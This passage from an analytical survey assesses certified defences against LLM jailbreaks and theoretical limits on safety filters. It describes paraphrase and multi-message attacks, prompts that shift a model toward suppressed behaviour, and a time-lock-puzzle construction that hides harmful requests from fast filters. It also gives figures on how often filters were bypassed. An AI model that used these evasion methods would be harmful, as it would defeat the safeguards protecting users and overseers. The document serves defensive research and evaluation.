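Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, analyse the filter's internal representation of a text rather than the prompt itself. A filter of the kind they studied represents a text as a long list of numbers. Its final layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a harm score between 0 and 1. They trained three filters for toxic language, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded the representations of 10,000 toxic texts as points. They then drew a box around these points, using the lowest value $l_i$ and the highest value $u_i$ along each axis.

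The lowest total anywhere in the box is easy to calculate, because each axis contributes its own minimum. With weights $w_i$ and a constant $b$, it is

$$z_{\min}=\sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i)+b$$

If even this total gives a score above the filter's threshold, the filter flags every point in the box. None of the three filters passed this test. Each would treat some points as safe, both in one large box and in smaller boxes drawn around clusters of texts.

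A point inside a box drawn around toxic texts need not correspond to any text. For example, a filter with two axes might add the two numbers and flag totals above 2. Toxic texts at (3, 0) and (0, 3) both total 3, so the filter catches them. The box around them also contains (0, 0), which passes as safe but may be nowhere near a toxic text. With thousands of axes, the corner that combines the worst value on every axis is even less likely to be realistic, and the researchers have no way to turn it back into words.

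The boxes contained real failures. Some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, well below the filters' normal thresholds of 0.37 to 0.80. But the researchers found these failures through ordinary testing, by running the filters on the texts. Any box drawn around a text that the filter misses has to fail, so the proof adds little to that test.

A pass would have meant more, but only for texts inside the box, and the single box for the Llama filter contained just 23% of held-out toxic texts. A pass would also have verified only the final layer, not the much larger part of the model that produces the representation.

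The probabilistic certificates replace the box with one or more bell-shaped distributions fitted to the same points. The final layer turns each of these into a bell curve of totals, so a standard formula gives the share above the threshold. At the thresholds that best balanced the two kinds of error, the share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering the thresholds until the filters caught all 100 toxic texts in a test sample raised the share to 98% for GPT-2 and 100% for BERT, but GPT-2 then also flagged 83 of 100 harmless texts and BERT flagged 59.

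These percentages apply to real texts only as far as the fitted curves match them. The Llama filter caught all 100 toxic texts in the sample and flagged only three harmless ones. This was far better than GPT-2's result, yet Llama's certified share was lower. The ordinary test is probably the better guide for choosing between the two filters.

### Paraphrases, conversations and new attacks

The table shows how far each certificate extends beyond the case it was designed for.

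| Certificate | Paraphrase | Several messages | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Only if a few changed characters defeat it | Each message separately | Only if it is as fragile as assumed |
| Fitted curve | Only if it behaves like the attacks measured | Each message separately | No |
| Shortened prompts | No | No | Yes, up to the length limit |
| Random deletion | Only if few tokens differ | No | Yes, up to the radius |
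| Verified filter | Only if it falls inside the region | Only if it falls inside the region | Only if it falls inside the region |

Instead of asking for a stranger's home address, someone can ask for help sending flowers to her door. The two requests have the same aim but share hardly any tokens, so a certificate with a radius of six tokens for one doesn't cover the other. The proof for random deletion relies on counting the incomplete copies that two prompts share, and two paraphrases share almost none.

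*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposes voting over paraphrases and summaries of the prompt instead. This suits the problem better but has no certificate, because there is no comparable way to count how often two prompts would produce the same rewrites.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested these defences on six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters, using 100 jailbreaks in ordinary language, most of them from public sources. On average, the attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time without a defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM, 13.2% with shortened prompts and 16.0% with voting over rewrites. Differences this small could easily be chance. Removing 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt made no difference. This doesn't contradict the certificate of Kumar and colleagues, because these prompts had no added string to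 remove.

On Phi-4, the attack success rate rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the random typing errors it adds can make a model comply when it was already close to doing so. The evidence for this is thin, because DeepSeek's rate also rose, from 0% to 11%, with a defence that checks shortened prompts and can only block requests. Variation between runs or errors by the judge can therefore apparently produce a change nearly as large.

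Harmful requests were a bigger problem when spread over a conversation. The researchers split them across four messages and ran 6,000 conversations with a monitor that reviewed the exchange after each message. The attacks succeeded in 42.1% of conversations, and the monitor flagged only 12% of the successful attacks, compared with 15% of the unsuccessful ones. DeepSeek had refused all 100 single prompts without a defence, but the attacks succeeded in 76% of its conversations. The researchers had to supply part of the monitor's decision rule themselves and didn't test SmoothLLM on conversations, so these figures show the attack's strength more than any certificate's performance.

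Certifying each message separately gives a bound that weakens with every message. A 99% guarantee per message, multiplied over 20 messages, falls to 82%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to improve on this by sorting messages into recurring types and bounding the worst sequence of types. But even a perfect guarantee for every message could miss the harm. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) argues that a conversation can become unsafe through a series of individually acceptable exchanges. A guardrail could treat the whole conversation as one prompt, but the attacker writes far more of it than any certified radius allows.

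Shortened prompts and random deletion have an advantage over testing when attacks are new, because their proofs don't depend on how the attacker found the changes. But an attacker who knows that the radius is six can still change seven tokens, or start from a harmful request that the filter never recognized. Certification can also show that a model is unsafe. *BEAVER* (2025), which describes the tool behind the email-address test in *Lumos*, reports with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in a privacy test were risky for each of five models. Impossibility theorems address whether any guardrail could cover every prompt, with no limit on the changes.

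## Can unsafe output be ruled out altogether?

No known method rules out every unsafe reply from a useful model that writes free text. Sampling gives every possible text some chance of appearing, though that chance is often too small to matter. Researchers have proved that, under certain conditions, some prompt will bring out a behaviour that training has suppressed, and that, under others, some model will defeat every fast filter. Ordinary software around the model can still completely block outputs and actions that an exact rule can describe.

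### Every text has some probability

At any positive temperature, softmax gives every token with a finite logit a probability above zero. If the software samples from the full distribution, it can therefore produce any sequence of those tokens, including harmful text.

Computers round very small probabilities to zero. In FP32, this happens below roughly $10^{-45}$, so at temperature 1 a token's probability becomes zero if its logit is more than about 100 below the highest logit. At temperature 0.1, a gap of about 10 is enough.

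The probability of one exact text is a poor guide to risk. A model that picks 200 tokens in a row, each with a probability of 50%, has written a reply whose probability was only about $6\times10^{-61}$. Risk depends on the total probability of all unsafe replies, which is the prompt's failure probability.

That total can be above zero and still negligible. Suppose a service answers a billion requests a day. If each request has a one-in-a-trillion chance of an unsafe reply, the service gives about one unsafe reply every three years. If the chance were $10^{-30}$, the service would almost certainly give none in a period as long as the age of the universe, and there would be no practical reason to want zero. But the failure probability depends on the prompt, which users choose.

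Greedy decoding and truncation set some probabilities to exactly zero, but only for a given prompt. In the earlier example, "Sorry" led "Sure" by three logits, and a top-p of 0.95 excluded "Sure" at temperature 1. If another wording cuts the lead to two, "Sorry" has a probability of only 88%, so top-p keeps "Sure", which has a probability of 12%. Under greedy decoding, the model chooses "Sure" every time if a wording reverses the lead.

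### How a longer prompt can revive a suppressed behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied how far a prompt can shift these probabilities. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of two components:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

Here $P_-$ behaves badly in some respect, $P_+$ behaves well, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component before anyone has typed anything. Safety training makes $\alpha$ small. A prompt $s$ then changes the weights by Bayes' rule, so that the odds of the bad component become

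$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Text that is much more likely under $P_-$ than under $P_+$ therefore moves the model towards $P_-$. Suppose $\alpha$ is one in a million and each sentence of the prompt is 20 times as likely under $P_-$ as under $P_+$. The weight of the bad component rises to 0.8% after three sentences, 14% after four, 76% after five and 98.5% after six. If training had made $\alpha$ a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only two or three more sentences.

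The theorem requires $\alpha$ to be above zero. It also requires the two components to stay distinguishable: in text drawn from $P_-$, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio must grow by more than some $\beta>0$ per sentence on average, however long the text gets. Finally, $P_-$ must behave badly after every possible prompt. On a scale from −1 to +1, its average score must never exceed some negative number $\gamma$. Under these conditions, a prompt of about

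$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences can bring the whole model's average score below $\gamma+\varepsilon$. In the example, $\beta$ is $\ln 20$, or about 3, and for an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 the formula gives six sentences.

Under some extra assumptions, Wolf and colleagues also show that common defences only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. A protective instruction at the start adds length roughly in proportion to its own. In a conversation, the model's refusals push it back towards $P_+$, so the user has to write more. Choosing the best of $n$ replies adds $(\log n)/\beta$ sentences, which is about one and a half for 100 replies in the example. Greedy decoding and top-p truncation don't help, because the model's whole distribution approaches $P_-$. A limit on prompt length could help in theory, but many ordinary requests are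 longer than six sentences.

### Do real models meet these conditions?

A positive probability of harm isn't enough for the theorem to apply. A model that ignores its prompt and gives a harmful reply 1% of the time always has a positive failure probability, but no prompt can raise it. The theorem describes models that treat the prompt as evidence about the kind of text they are continuing. Real models do this to a large extent, which is how they pick up a style from a few examples. But training might also make a model more guarded as hostile text builds up, and such a model wouldn't fit the mixture so well. The theorem also requires $P_-$ to behave badly after every prompt, which is a strong assumption, since even a rude person answers some questions politely.

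Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used Llama 2 13B Chat as the good component and a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as the bad one. In their main test, on agreeableness, they predicted from a curve fitted to the results that the chat model would turn disagreeable after about three sentences, and it did so at about that length. A protective instruction delayed the change by about one sentence. Across the behaviours they studied, they estimated $\alpha$ at between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion, so even a very small starting weight gave little protection.

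This is decent evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from one family of 2023 models and covers only two attitudes, agreeableness and hostility to immigration. Although a rude prompt can draw out rudeness, dangerous knowledge may be different, because no prompt can draw out correct instructions that the model never learned. The theorem also applies only to the next sentence of the reply.

Wolf and colleagues estimated $\beta$ to be about five times as large for the chat model as for the base model without safety training. This finding would be worrying if it held up, because safety training may then make a bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out with the right text. They leave this as a conjecture.

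### A model that no fast filter can protect

The mixture theorem doesn't cover filters that block harmful prompts. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no fast filter can tell harmful prompts from ordinary ones, provided that certain cryptographic puzzles exist.

The filter in their theorem has access to the prompt but not the model's internal workings, and it has to let ordinary prompts through. It must also be much faster than the model. In lecture notes from MIT (2026), the filter gets only $t^{\varepsilon}$ steps if the model takes $t$, where $\varepsilon$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If $\varepsilon$ is one half, the filter gets a million steps when the model takes a trillion.

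The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which their creator can make quickly but nobody else can solve without a set amount of computation. In the standard version, the solver squares a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by $n$ each time. Starting from 2 with $n=77$, ten squarings give 16. The puzzle's creator knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can use this to reduce the calculation to $2^4=16$. When $n$ has hundreds of digits and the puzzle calls for billions of squarings, the creator still finishes almost at once, while everyone else has to do each step in turn. Cryptographers believe that no shortcut exists without the factors, but they haven't proved it.

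Ball and colleagues encrypt a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key, so that the puzzle and the encrypted request together look random. A program that writes ordinary prompts makes random choices between words. If the random-looking data determines those choices, the result still reads like an ordinary prompt. They construct a model that recovers the data from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. To recognize these prompts, a fast filter would have to extract information from the puzzle in less time than it takes to solve, which is assumed to be impossible.

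### Does this mean deployed filters fail?

The theorem shows that such a model exists, but nobody has shown that a deployed model is one. Ball, Gluch and colleagues concede in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (ICLR 2026) that the constructed model's behaviour "may seem contrived". They reply that an outsider who imposes a filter without access to the model's weights needs it to work for every model. This is a good reply for a regulator who doesn't trust the developer. But a company that filters its own model needs the filter to work only for that model, and the theorem doesn't show whether that filter will fail.

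The 2025 version also cites experience in cryptography, where attackers have exploited weaknesses that once looked artificial. Its example is a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which attackers stole over $60 million. This history is a reason to take the theorem seriously as a warning, but it doesn't show how likely a similar failure is here.

Some filters also fall outside the theorem. One that used a tenth of the model's computation would eventually exceed the $t^{\varepsilon}$ limit as $t$ grew. Ball and colleagues' conclusion that resources for safety "must match or exceed" those for capability therefore goes further than their proof. A probe that reads the model's internal state, like the one in Anthropic's stacked filters, has access to more than the prompt. An output filter could still catch a harmful answer if the model wrote it in plain language.

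Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem for output filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. In their construction, judging whether a reply is harmful takes far more computation than the filter can do. A realistic counterpart might be a long business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of clients. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognize.

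Their experiments show that real filters miss many attacks. Of 1,097 jailbreak prompts, Llama Guard 2 let through 34% and ShieldGemma 79%. The gap in computing power between filter and model can't be the whole reason, because Llama Guard 2 has 8 billion parameters, more than two of the three models it was guarding. With disguises inspired by the theorem, Llama Guard 2 let through 66 to 88% of the prompts, though these figures count prompts that passed the filter, whether or not a model then gave a harmful answer.

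Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that a related attack obtained forbidden answers from Google's Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Attackers can therefore exploit a gap between filter and model in at least some deployed systems. The "always" in the title is still too strong, because the theorem doesn't cover every model or every filter.

### Does harmful output level off above zero?

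In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) looked for a limit to filtering in practice. Their simplest filter drew up to 64 replies to each prompt and returned the one it scored as least risky. The table shows how often the returned reply counted as harmful.

| Model | 1 reply | 16 replies | 64 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 42% | 28% | 26% |
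| Nemotron Super, 70B | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron 3 Super, 120B | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Two other filter designs did slightly worse. Dutt and colleagues conclude that the rate levels off at a "harm floor" above zero. The flattening is clearest for the smallest model. For the largest, the rate halved between 1 and 16 replies. If it kept falling along the same power law, it would reach 8.5% at 64 replies, close to the measured 9%, so the results for this model are consistent with a slow decline that never levels off.

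The researchers' method of measuring harm could also create a floor. They labeled replies automatically, using signs such as exploit terminology, step-by-step instructions and phrases typical of refusals. Many prompts concerned cybersecurity, where a safe explanation of how to fix a flaw may contain the same words as an attack. If one prompt in ten led to such words in all 64 replies, the measured rate could never fall below 10%, even if the model wrote nothing harmful. Keywords can also miss real harm, so the true rates could be higher or lower than those measured. Dutt and colleagues list the keyword labels as a limitation and don't present their floors as definitive.

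The filters also had to return one of the replies they had drawn, so if all 64 were harmful, the user got a harmful one. A filter that could refuse instead might reach a much lower rate of harmful replies, but it would also wrongly refuse more requests.

Their theory doesn't establish a permanent minimum rate of harmful output either. It assumes that safety training preserves support, meaning that every reply possible before training remains possible afterwards. For one class of filters, they derive a minimum harmful rate proportional to $d/m$, where $d$ measures the complexity of the harm and $m$ is the number of times the filter may query the model. This minimum is above zero for any fixed $m$, but it halves whenever $m$ doubles. The argument can also apply only to filters that must return something the model wrote, since a filter that always apologizes never produces harmful output.

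### The argument from Gödel's theorem

*Robust AI Security and Alignment: A Sisyphean Endeavor?* (Vassilev, 2025) argues that no finite set of guardrails can stop every jailbreak. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026, and NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, announced it as a mathematical proof.

The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev applies it to the statement that every program which outputs a certain prompt $x$ is longer than $n$. Suppose a reliable checker could prove this about some prompt for a very large $n$. A short program could then search through all possible proofs, find this one and output the prompt. But that program would be shorter than $n$, which contradicts the proof. So the checker can never prove the statement about any prompt, although it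 is true of infinitely many.

This result is about how far a prompt can be compressed, which has nothing to do with whether the prompt is harmful or gets past a guardrail. In the proof, $x$ even comes from the prompts that the policy already blocks. A guardrail that refuses everything would stop every jailbreak, and no proof about program lengths is needed to build one. The proof therefore doesn't show that some prompt evades every policy.

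NIST advises organizations to keep searching for new jailbreaks, update their guardrails and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This advice is sensible because of the long record of successful attacks, not because of this proof.

### What software can exclude completely

To exclude an output completely, software has to block it for every prompt, whereas a certificate covers only a limited set of altered prompts. Software can do this by setting the logits of forbidden tokens to minus infinity as the model writes, which makes their probabilities exactly zero, or by checking the finished output and discarding anything that breaks a rule.

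Suppose a bank has an assistant that answers customers and makes small payments. For each response, the model fills in a payee, an amount and a message. The bank's software makes a payment only if the amount is between £0 and £100 and the customer has already approved the payee. No prompt can then make the assistant send £5,000 to a stranger. The bank can rely on this without understanding the model or predicting new jailbreaks, but it must make sure that the software works correctly and that the assistant has no other way of moving money.

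The rule excludes only what it states, so it would not stop fifty payments of £100, which also come to £5,000. The bank needs a daily limit too. The bank might allow larger payments if the customer confirms them, and Vassilev includes this kind of approval step among guardrails on actions. The software can guarantee that no large payment goes out without a confirmation, but the assistant's message might mislead the customer into giving one.

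The message is free text, so it can pass every formal check and still give terrible advice, such as "Your account is at risk. Withdraw your savings today and hand them to our courier." The software can check that a message has fewer than 300 characters and contains no digits, which would block account numbers written as digits. The model could still spell out an account number in words, and nobody has an exact rule that recognizes bad advice in every wording.

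The bank could go further and let the model choose only from 50 approved messages. The model could then no longer send the message about the courier, but it could still send an approved message in the wrong situation, such as telling someone with a stolen card that they don't need to do anything.
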